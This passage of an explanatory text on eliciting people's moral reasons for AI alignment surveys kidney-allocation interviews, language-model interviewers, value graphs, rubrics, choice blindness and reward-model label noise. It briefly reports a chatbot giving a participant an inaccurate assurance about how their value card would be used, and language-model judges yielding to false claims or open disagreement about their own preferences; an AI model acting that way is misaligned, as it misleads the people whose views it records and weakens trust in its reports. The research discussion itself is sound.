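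Points avoid part of the problem, because the person then weighs patients against patients, which is closer to a tragic trade-off. But someone who thinks that no amount of convenience can justify a death has no exchange rate to report, in points or in dollars. They may be following a rule in which one consideration always comes first, like the participant in the kidney interviews who looked at years of life before anything else, rather than avoiding the question. A survey could offer "I would not trade this at any price" as an answer and ask why, so that the researcher can tell such a rule from a protest against the method.

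When people refuse to make a trade-off, those who run the system still have to make it. The designers of a composite kidney score, for example, have to set its weights even if the public won't.

### Bidding on someone else's kidney

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure rewards honesty because Ana receives the answer she buys. A survey participant who bids for patient B receives nothing, and if nobody collects the money, bidding $500 when $50 would be accurate doesn't affect them. Collecting the money would give them a reason to be careful, but it would also mean that a hospital was selling places in the queue.

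Moral concern can lead people to give up money for strangers, as donors did in Cavaillé and colleagues' study. But a donation is an imperfect measure of that concern because it also depends on the donor's generosity and how effective they think the charity is.

A developer could give people a stake without using money by making their votes binding. It could put ten disputed rules for a chatbot to a panel, give each member 100 points to vote with and promise to adopt the winning side on every rule. Members who care how the chatbot treats other people would then have a reason to put their points on the rules that matter most to them. They would also have a reason to save points on rules whose outcome seems certain, so a member who puts few points on a rule could be confident of the result rather than indifferent to it.

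Whitfill and Slocum's annotators earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for accuracy, which the researchers measured by how well annotators agreed. Such a bonus encourages care on factual questions, but on moral questions it encourages people to guess what the others will bid, and an annotator with an unusual view earns more by hiding it.

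## Asking people for their reasons

A bid shows how much a person cares about a decision, but not why. Someone who spends 15 of their 100 points on patient B may be thinking of the extra years of life, or of something that wasn't in the survey. The researcher has to guess the reason, and that guess affects what a machine does with the next patient.

### One choice that fits two rules

Suppose a person picks patient A over patient B to receive a kidney. A has a dependant and has waited 5 years, while B has no dependants and has waited 3. The choice fits both the rule "patients with dependants go first" and the rule "whoever has waited longest goes first", but these rules lead to different choices for other patients. If patient C has no dependants and has waited 7 years, and patient D has two dependants and has just joined the list, the first rule gives the kidney to D and the second gives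 it to C.

If the person adds "because A has waited longer", the researcher can predict, without asking, that they would pick C over D. Knowing which consideration decided the case lets the researcher extend the judgment to patients the person has never seen.

An explanation can still fit more than one rule. In the kidney interviews, some people took waiting time to mean suffering on dialysis, while others took it to mean a place in the queue. Suppose patient E has waited six years without needing dialysis. If someone explains a choice by saying "Because A has waited longer," the interviewer can't tell whether E's six years would count, and has to ask why the wait mattered.

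People's reasons can also involve facts that the survey left out. Some interview participants thought dependants mattered mainly when they were young. The patient descriptions gave the number of dependants but not their ages, so choices between those patients could not have revealed this rule.

### What a weighted sum misses

Keswani and colleagues asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that designs the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first said which features of a patient should and shouldn't count. They then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their reasoning. A program built the first pair from two features that the participant had just called relevant, so that one feature favoured one patient and the other feature favoured the other patient. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone.

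Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. One treated dependants as a yes-or-no matter, because the suffering seemed enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. If having any dependants is worth 1 point to this person, the closest fit a weighted sum can give for patients with zero, one and two dependants is half a point per dependant, because it has to value each one equally. This undervalues the first dependant by half a point and overvalues the second by the same amount. Collecting more answers won't fix this, but a researcher who knows the reason can replace the number of dependants with a yes-or-no feature for having any.

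Thresholds on the difference between two patients are harder to handle. One participant ignored a two-year gap in waiting time because it was small. Three otherwise identical patients might have waited 0, 2 and 4 years. Someone who ignores two-year gaps but not four-year gaps would be indifferent between the first and second patients, and between the second and third, yet prefer the third to the first. No set of utilities can reproduce these judgments, because the first two would make all three utilities equal.

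Participants also described weights that changed with the case. One normally favoured people who had waited a long time, but would let a new patient with only a year to live go ahead of someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less. In a plain weighted sum, a year of waiting counts the same however urgent the other patient's need is. A researcher can add a term for each pair of features that might interact, but six features make 15 pairs, and which terms are needed varies from person to person.

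Some remarks of this kind are compatible with a weighted sum. Another participant said they put more weight on waiting time in the third pair because the two patients were more similar in other ways. This person may have been describing an ordinary weighted sum, since waiting time has more influence on the result when other differences shrink, even if its weight stays the same. Keswani and colleagues instead treat the remark as describing a change in importance.

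Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. Some wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their judgment. Someone who has to guess a missing fact may guess differently a week later, and if their choice changes as a result, the reversal would look like random error. One person who chose a patient added that they "wouldn't sleep well" afterwards, which a dataset of choices would not record.

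The interviews covered only three pairs per person, too few to show whether people would follow their stated rules in new cases. They do suggest that asking people to explain particular choices is more informative than asking them to pick a general strategy. When the interviewers presented five strategies and asked which one fitted, many people confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

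### A language model that asks the questions

Each of these interviews needed a researcher to conduct it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave the interviewer's job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. They call the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. One of their three test topics was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread:

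1. The researchers give the model the topic and the conversation so far.
2. The model writes the question it expects to reveal most, on a point it hasn't covered yet. In one version it proposes an edge case, in another it asks a yes-or-no question, and in the third it asks an open question. The person can answer in their own words in all three.
3. After five minutes, the questions stop.
4. The model reads the conversation and a list of new situations. For each one, it estimates the probability that the person would find the theft acceptable.
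5. The person judges the same situations, and the researchers compare the answers with the estimates.

In one edge case, a participant considered stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, and answered that it would be fine to do so to feed a family but not to get back at the corporation. A plain "yes" would have left out the motive, and the model might then have predicted that this person would accept theft as revenge.

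The bread task had 121 participants, about 30 for each method. The researchers scored the model by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. They also measured how quickly the score improved over the five minutes. With all three kinds of question, the model predicted answers significantly better than it did with no information about the person.

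The harder comparison was with people who spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their views, which the model then read. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three tasks, but the difference in the moral task was not statistically significant. With 30 people per method, the study could detect only large differences. The study shows that a short conversation gives a model useful information about someone's moral views, but it doesn't settle whether a conversation is better than a paragraph.

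Li and colleagues compared GATE with labelled examples only for recommending articles, because they had no ready-made collection of moral cases. For the labelled examples, 61 people marked which existing articles they would read. The model predicted people's tastes significantly better after asking open questions than after seeing these labels. The study therefore can't show whether asking for reasons works better than collecting plain verdicts on moral cases.

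Participants rated how mentally demanding their task was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering the model's questions less demanding than writing a paragraph. The evidence is less clear on whether it was also less demanding than labelling examples. According to the abstract, the conversations took less effort than labelling, but the results section lists labelling among the easiest tasks, and the caption to the effort ratings describes GATE only as equally or less demanding. The comparison with labelling existing examples again comes only from the article task.

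People also overestimate how much of their views a paragraph covers. After writing about the bread, participants rated this coverage at 5.4 out of 7 on average, but the rating fell to 4.8 once they had seen the test situations. In a task about valid email addresses, one person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk and then accepted one that ended in .edu. An interviewer can bring up such cases before the person finishes.

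Part of GATE's advantage over having no information may come from the test's design. Participants could look back at their earlier answers while they judged the new situations. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it had changed, but couldn't check whether they did. Participants who tried to be consistent with their earlier answers would be easier to predict, even if those answers were wrong.

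The team also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 role-playing people with views such as Kantian or utilitarian ethics. For articles and email addresses, the methods that did well with these simulated people also tended to do well with real ones. This wasn't true for the bread task, so researchers comparing moral interviews still need human participants.

### From interviews to a map of values

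GATE predicts what one person will say. A chatbot that serves millions of people needs guidance that draws on many of them, and Klingefjord and colleagues designed moral graph elicitation to produce it. Participants picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework. The third asks which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The procedure then has five steps:

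1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the person replies with a slogan or a rule, it asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves, or about somebody they admire.
2. The model turns the conversation into a "values card", with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity. The person can ask for changes.
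3. A program merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another in a particular context. Participants each read three stories and judge whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agrees, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one.
5. An algorithm uses the arrows to rank the values in each context.

Here, a new value is wiser than an old one if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value makes clear what was important in the old one or balances it with something else. In the parenting question, participants saw a move from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity as a gain in wisdom, since both can give a child a sense of achievement. They saw no such gain in a move from curiosity to a healthy family environment, which is a different concern.

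Klingefjord and colleagues ran the procedure with 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median time was 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

The ranking algorithm is PageRank, which researchers at Stanford University developed for web pages. Each value starts with a small score and passes most of its total along its arrows. Suppose that people judge A wiser than three other values, D wiser than A, and E wiser than two further values. If a value with no arrows pointing at it scores 1, and each value passes on 85% of its score, the results are:

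| Value | Arrows pointing at it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 4.02 |
| A | 3 | 3.55 |
| E | 2 | 2.70 |

D wins with a single arrow because it inherits A's support. That makes sense if D really improves on A, but D's victory depends on one comparison, and few people judged each comparison. With 500 participants and three stories each, the 100 arrows had at most 15 judgments each on average.

The researchers hoped this method would rank values grounded in relevant experience highest. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgments came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result covers only one value on one question. Counting it as a success also assumes that people who have faced a decision have a wiser view of it,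 which many people in the abortion debate would dispute.

Participants liked the process, and 89.1% felt that it represented them well. The team also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair. The paper's appendix treats this figure as evidence that people endorsed the wiser value over their own, but people can think an outcome is fair without agreeing with it, as when they accept losing a vote.

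To test whether the values carry over to new situations, the researchers asked participants which cards would be wise to use for the question they had picked. Participants approved 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. These similar rates suggest that the values generalize, but a random selection of cards would have been a harder test, because the program had first selected the cards closest in meaning to the participant's own value.

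### Reasons as scoring criteria

A developer can also turn reasons into a rubric, a checklist for scoring a chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Public input on model behavior* describes a dataset from the company's CoVal project that pairs people's assessments of four replies with their written rationales. These rationales explain judgments of existing replies, but a developer can use a criterion such as "cite evidence from real trials" to score new ones. NVIDIA's researchers similarly extracted yes-or-no principles from annotators' comments.

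In CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues first had participants rank the four replies to a prompt. Participants then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a reply should avoid this) to 10 (a reply should do this), and could write and rate criteria of their own. After language models had removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. The full version of the rubric scores a reply by adding up the criteria it meets:

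$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{k\ \text{met}}\bar r_k\,n_k^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average rating of criterion $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but with diminishing returns.

Some criteria contradict each other. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the reply to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The team therefore made a short version with at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For this prompt, the criteria are that the chatbot should warn about legal risks, challenge sexist stereotypes, point out the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage advertising for men only. The short version leaves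 out the moral objection, so someone who read only that version wouldn't know that participants had asked the chatbot to call the discrimination wrong.

The short version of the rubric predicted participants' combined ranking of new replies about as well as the full one did, so most of the roughly 15 criteria per prompt added little to the prediction. The test was favourable to the rubric because the team had rewritten one of the three replies to each prompt to satisfy more of the criteria. The replies therefore differed partly in what the rubric measures.

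Rubrics are attractive mainly because people can dispute individual criteria. If somebody objects to one, the developer can remove it and see whether the ranking of the replies changes. Developers can't do this with a reward model trained on choices, because nobody can identify the part of the model that contains the objectionable view.

### Questions that suggest an answer

An interviewer can suggest a reason that the participant hasn't given. In the bread task, GPT-4 asked one participant how they viewed the role of social systems in creating situations where people feel compelled to steal. The question assumes that social systems play such a role, so anyone who blames theft on character has to reject that premise before answering.

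Li and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing people who had talked with the model and people who had only written a paragraph. The two groups answered "yes" to the test situations at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would miss influence that pushed different people in opposite directions.

CoVal's ready-made criteria could have a similar effect, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria may anchor people's answers. Asking people for their own criteria before showing them the list would reduce the problem.

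Moral graph elicitation is the most likely to sway participants, because GPT-4 writes each story to make a change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story may sway people and that nobody yet knows by how much. Researchers could measure this by giving half of the participants a story in which someone moves between the same two values in the opposite direction. If a majority of each group approves of its story, the arrow between the two values reflects how well GPT-4 writes, and the program should leave it out of the graph.

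### What the interpreting model gets wrong

A language model that summarizes a person's reasons can leave out the part that matters most to them. Klingefjord and colleagues report a conversation with a Christian participant who opposed abortion. GPT-4 summarized the participant's view in a card called "Religious Adherence", an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed only if the user was a Christian, and explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own.

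The chatbot asked twice more whether the card was acceptable. The participant's last answer was still "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value. The printed card omits that condition, so following it with a Muslim user would mean doing what the participant had rejected. The chatbot had also assured them that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the study's purpose was to combine everyone's cards into shared guidance.

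When the team later checked the merged cards with participants, 95% felt that theirs represented them well, so such errors may be uncommon. But people may approve a card without foreseeing how a program will apply it. Showing them two or three replies based on the card would be a better check than asking whether they like its wording.

Mistakes can also arise when somebody applies a criterion to a reply. In one CoVal example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One criterion requires the reply to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The published scores credit a reply by the chat version of GPT-5 with doing this, but it doesn't. It leaves blanks for the family to fill in with its own beliefs and recommends kindness to everybody. Because the criterion and the reply are both public, a reader can spot the mistake,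 which would be much harder with a single score from a reward model.

GATE has no card or checklist to inspect. The same model asks the questions and makes the predictions, and it relies on assumptions about what people usually think when the conversation doesn't cover something. Suppose the new situation is about bread that the shop would otherwise throw away, and the conversation didn't mention waste. The model will still give a probability, which is likely to be most wrong for people with unusual views. A researcher can detect this by asking for the prediction twice, with and without the conversation. If the two match, the person's answers probably didn't affect that prediction.

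### Who can put a view into words

The reasons people write depend on their language skills and effort, as Hitzig and colleagues note about their own participants. In a survey of pairwise choices, a hesitant writer's answer counts as much as a fluent writer's.

CoVal's scoring formula shows how large the effect can be. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 4, it is worth 8 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If one participant writes a criterion and rates it 8, it is also worth 8 points, because participants' own criteria are not shown to anyone else and so have only one rating. One person who writes a criterion can therefore have as much influence on the score as 16 people who only give a rating, and someone who writes three can have three times as much.

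Cleaning the entries may add to this advantage. The team removed "be neutral and take a position on one side" because it seemed contradictory. For a different prompt, about universal basic income, they kept a criterion that the reply should cover the positives and negatives in order to reach a conclusion. The writer of the removed entry may have wanted much the same thing but put it less clearly. A live interviewer could have asked what they meant.

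If other participants rated every written criterion, one person's sentence would count for less, but people who write easily would still decide which criteria get onto the list.

### Reasons too vague to decide a case

Some reasons can support either answer. In the kidney interviews, several people appealed to fairness. Some meant that whoever had waited longest should go first, while others meant that counting dependants at all was unfair to people without children. In the choice between A and B, the first idea favours A, while the second removes one of A's advantages. Recording only "fairness" therefore doesn't give a program enough information to choose a patient.

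Broad agreement can make this worse, because vague statements are easy to agree with. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by the AI company Anthropic, members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues note that one popular principle was that the AI should always do the right thing. Their own cards are more specific, but a card with the instruction to notice signs of curiosity still doesn't settle how long a chatbot should let a child put off homework.

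Even a clear reason can leave some cases undecided. "Ten extra years matter more than one dependant" settles the choice between A and B, but not whom to choose if B would gain only three more years than A. An interviewer can find such gaps by having two people independently apply the reason to a new pair of patients. If they give the kidney to different patients, the interviewer needs to ask another question. If they agree, the person who gave the reason should still see the result, because that person may reject it and realize they left something out.

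## How far stated reasons explain a choice

An interviewer who asks why someone picked patient A assumes the person knows. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s, mostly by setting up choices whose causes they knew and the participants didn't.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

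In another of their experiments, 152 students read part of a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the story's impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own reactions as an outsider would, by working out what could plausibly have caused them.

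On this theory, people get their reasons right when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible. The features in a kidney survey usually meet both conditions. A patient's position on the screen doesn't, so someone swayed by it would probably mention dependants or waiting time instead. The studies don't show how often people give wrong reasons in everyday life, because the researchers chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes.

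*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper choosing stockings might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and took the pair that seemed finest, without knowing why the last pair seemed finest. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a researcher predict her next choice, because she may choose differently if someone rearranges the stockings.

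### When people know what they weighed

The evidence is more favourable to stated reasons when people choose between options with several listed features. In the five studies of *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between such options, for example homes to rent, and then reported how much each feature had counted. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as guessing would produce. Decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

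These tasks resemble a kidney survey far more than the stocking study does. A correlation of 0.57 still leaves plenty of room for error, since it means that people's reports account for only about a third of the variation in the fitted weights. The researchers also limit their conclusion to controlled settings and the kinds of choice they tested.

Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choices, reports much poorer self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of 471 participants gave the highest ranks to the factors that their choices suggested mattered most. But each person made just 27 choices between foods that varied in nine ways, so many of the mismatches may come from rough estimates of how much each factor mattered rather than from poor self-knowledge.

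### Explaining a choice one didn't make

A researcher can test a person's explanation more directly by secretly swapping the option they chose for the one they rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

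Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and counting suspicions they voiced afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. The researchers call this choice blindness. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a swap. On average, explanations of swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so those features couldn't have been the reasons for the original choice. Others fitted only the original face. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

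The trick also works with moral opinions, which matter more to most participants than faces do. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and had them rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with twelve moral statements. A hidden strip of paper then reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail to fight terrorism now appeared to have agreed that it should. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain these answers.

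Participants noticed about 47% of the reversed answers, including those they only said afterwards had seemed wrong. 69% of people accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. The experimenter summed up each altered answer with a question such as "so you do agree that...?", which may have encouraged some people to go along with it.

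Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick before the 2010 Swedish election. They altered about seven of each participant's twelve answers on party policy, enough to put most people on the opposite political side. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers when explaining them. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among people whose answers were unaltered.

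The finding that 48% of participants were open to switching sides overstates the effect of the trick, because the figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after it. About 29% began with a preference and then became undecided or changed sides.

Other studies found weaker effects. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Even when participants didn't report a problem, they were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, so part of the original opinion seems to have survived. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of 161 altered answers. Researchers therefore have no single rate of choice blindness to apply to a new survey.

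People can also reject an outcome without knowing what they wanted. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action.

*Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people look at their own survey answers and infer why they must have given them, an explanation close to Nisbett and Wilson's. A person who sees "agree" beside a statement can usually think of a good argument for it, whether or not that argument influenced the answer.

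### Swapped replies in AI annotation

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on the kind of comparison developers use to train reward models. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of AI replies and explained ten of their choices, each on a separate page. On four of those pages, the program showed only the reply the worker had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

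This produced 200 explanations of swapped replies. Language models sorted them by what they referred to, and Wu reports checking the results by hand:

| The explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| said that this was not the reply the person had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| fitted the reply the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| fitted the swapped reply on the page | 42 | 21% |
| was too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

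One worker had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and one of the brightest objects in the sky. The worker praised this second reply as specific and accurate, and quoted the remark about brightness.

Workers did not notice 91% of the swaps, but only 21% of the explanations in the table clearly justified the wrong reply. A larger share matched the original choice, which suggests that these workers remembered something about why they had made it. The vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", are not evidence either way.

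The test for detection was also strict. A worker had to state in the explanation that the page showed the wrong reply, and criticizing that reply didn't count. Eleven people reported the error this way at least once. Another nine described the swap only in the questionnaire at the end. Some of them may have noticed at the time and assumed it was a software fault, or may have realized only when they thought back while answering the questionnaire.

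Wu also told fifteen language models, all released before 2026, that they had preferred the reply they had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. Some relied on the reasons they had written earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted 1.5% of the false statements when those reasons were there and 51.7% when it had given only its choice. Models that resisted the false statement often gave in to open disagreement. When the experimenter correctly named a model's choice but argued for the other reply, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. So a language model used as a judge may not have a stable preference with reasons behind it.

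### What flipped labels do to a reward model

To estimate the effect of unreliable preferences on training, Wu took a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and flipped some of the labels at random, so that the worse reply counted as the better one. The smaller of two reward models then lost little accuracy in predicting which reply people preferred:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
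|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The gap between the better and worse replies' scores shrank much faster, halving once 16% of the labels were wrong, or 33% for a larger model. Wu takes this as evidence that the usual accuracy test misses serious damage.

Part of that shrinkage is what a sound model should report. If people pick the better reply with probability $p$ and someone flips a share $s$ of the labels, the better reply wins this share of the comparisons:

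$$p' = p(1-s)+(1-p)s$$

With $p=75\%$ and $s=20\%$, the better reply still wins 65% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62 because the data contain more disagreement, but the order stays the same. With enough data, random flips can't reverse the order if they affect fewer than half of the labels.

In a better test of harm, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 replies, and a model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The benefit of choosing from more replies shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, although the models trained on flipped labels kept giving their own picks higher scores. When half the labels were flipped, the benefit disappeared, because such labels contain no information about which reply is better.

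Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more harm than flipping the 30% with the largest gaps. This would be worrying if annotators lost track of their choices mainly on close pairs. But Wu's evidence for that pattern comes from language models, and the experiment with human workers didn't measure how strongly they preferred each reply.

The two halves of the study therefore can't be combined to estimate how many ordinary labels are wrong, and the 91% is not an error rate for ordinary annotation, where nobody swaps the replies. In the experiment, people chose before the replies were swapped, so failing to notice the swap doesn't change the stored choice. In the training test, the wrong labels came from a program, not the annotators.

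The swaps are more directly relevant to the written explanations that some developers collect after a choice. A person may describe what is good about the reply in front of them rather than what led them to choose it. In Wu's study, explanations given after undetected swaps were similar to genuine ones in length and timing. Without a swap, the strengths a person describes will often be the reasons for their choice, because they did choose that reply, but a reader can't tell from a fluent explanation whether they are.

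### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people for reasons can also change their preferences. In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who weren't asked for reasons. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses made choices that agreed less with the opinions of people who knew the courses.

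Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preference to match. Someone might find it easier to describe a jam's texture than its taste, and so give texture too much weight.

In the jam study, the researchers could call the changed ratings worse because they had the experts' ranking to compare them with. A moral question has no such ranking, so a similar change would show only that explaining affects the answer. The change might even be an improvement, as it may have been for the kidney interview participants who changed their minds while explaining their choices. A survey can measure the change by asking half of the participants for reasons before they choose and the other half afterwards.

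### Verdicts without reasons

Some people stand by a moral judgment after giving up every reason for it. Around 2000, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed roughly thirty students about stories written to rule out the usual objections. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then dropped the reason but still said the act was wrong, and some said they couldn't explain why.

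Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He uses it to support his social intuitionist model, in which moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and people look for reasons afterwards.

One reply is that the students had reasons the interviewer refused to count. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues reported that many participants didn't believe the encounter would be harmless. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if it doesn't rest on harm. After allowing for both groups, the researchers found almost nobody who was truly dumbfounded. The philosopher Peter Railton compares the story to one about siblings who play Russian roulette for fun and come away unharmed. Their luck doesn't make the decision a good one, and someone could object to Julie and Mark's decision in the same way.

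Cillian McHugh and colleagues argued in 2020 that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a judgment is based on it. They looked for people who mentioned harm without prompting, endorsed it as a reason and applied it consistently to other risky activities, such as contact sports. Few people did all three, and many of the rest admitted they had no reason for their judgment.

Choice blindness doesn't clearly support Haidt's model either. Hall and colleagues point out that if moral judgments came from gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong, yet participants accepted more than half of them. Arguing for the reversed view seems to have shaped what participants thought, which gives reasoning a larger role than it has in Haidt's model.

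A developer who records only judgments that come with a reason would lose those that people can't explain. Some of these may be prejudices, but others may reflect experience that is hard to put into words.

### Causes and principles

All of this evidence concerns whether a reason caused a choice. A reason can also be a principle that the person accepts and is willing to be held to. For example, other courts apply the principle in a judge's written opinion to later cases without asking whether it originally persuaded the judge.

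Suppose someone picks patient A partly because A appeared at the top of the screen, then explains the choice by saying that patients with dependants should come first. That answer is an incomplete or false account of what caused the choice. But if the person still accepts the principle after learning that it will sometimes favour a patient with fewer years to gain, it is reasonable to record it as one of their values. They would probably be appalled if a hospital ranked patients by position on the screen, even if position predicted their own choices well.

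So a researcher has to decide whether to predict what people will choose or to record the principles they want others to follow:

| Feature | Affects the person's choices | The person thinks it should count | Use it to predict choices | Use it in a hospital's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position on the screen | yes | no | yes | no |
| Waiting time | no | yes | no | perhaps |

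The bottom row is the hardest because the person may have overlooked waiting time when choosing, or may like the sound of a principle they wouldn't follow. Someone has to show them the conflict and ask which answer they stand by.

Agreeing with a principle once, on the spot, is weak evidence that a person holds it, so endorsements need checking too. In Hall and colleagues' moral survey, many participants sincerely defended a view they had rejected minutes earlier.

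### Testing a reason on new cases

To find out whether a reason explains a choice, a researcher can change the feature it names and leave everything else alone. In the running example, A has a dependant and has waited five years, while B would gain ten more years of life and has waited three. Suppose someone picks A and says it is because of the dependant. Two new pairs separate four possible explanations:

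| Change to patient A | Only the dependant mattered | Only the wait mattered | Both were needed | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependants | picks B | picks A | picks B | picks A |
| Waited only three years | picks A | picks B | picks B | picks A |

If the person picks A without the dependant and B with the shorter wait, the reason they gave probably didn't decide the choice. One answer to each pair isn't enough, because people sometimes reverse close choices. It is safer to mix several such pairs with unrelated ones, so that participants don't notice what the researcher is testing and answer just to seem consistent.

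A stated reason should also predict choices better than a stranger's guess at it. Nisbett and Wilson found that students who hadn't read the passage described its supposed effect as well as those who had. A researcher could make a similar comparison by showing the original choice to someone else, asking for the likely reason, and using both reasons to predict the first person's answers to new pairs. If both predict equally well, the person's own explanation adds nothing to what an observer could guess. Ten new pairs give only a rough test, because someone answering at random would match a reason's predictions on at least eight of them about 5% of the time.

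To test whether the person endorses a principle, the researcher looks for a case in which it conflicts with their choice, shows the person both and asks which they want to change. If they change the choice, they are treating the principle as binding. If they add an exception, such as "unless the other patient would gain thirty more years", the researcher can try the revised principle on another case. If they give up the principle, it shouldn't go into the rules, even if it sounded convincing in the interview.

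The researcher should then ask again after a week or two without showing the earlier answers, because people tend to defend whatever appears under their name. Half of the participants could see the opposite principle this time. Someone who first accepts "dependants should count" and later accepts "dependants should make no difference" has either changed their mind or has no settled view, and the researcher needs to ask which before a program applies either principle to a patient.

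## When two formats give different answers

A person can answer a question the same way every week and still answer differently when a researcher asks it in another format. For example, they might always choose patient B over patient A but rate A higher whenever they judge the patients one at a time. A researcher who repeated only one of these questions would not find the conflict.

Most methods assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent formats reveal the same preferences. For prices, the assumption has an exact meaning. If $C$ is the price a person puts on a bet and $X$ is any sum of money, then

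$$\text{the person prefers the bet to } X \iff C > X$$

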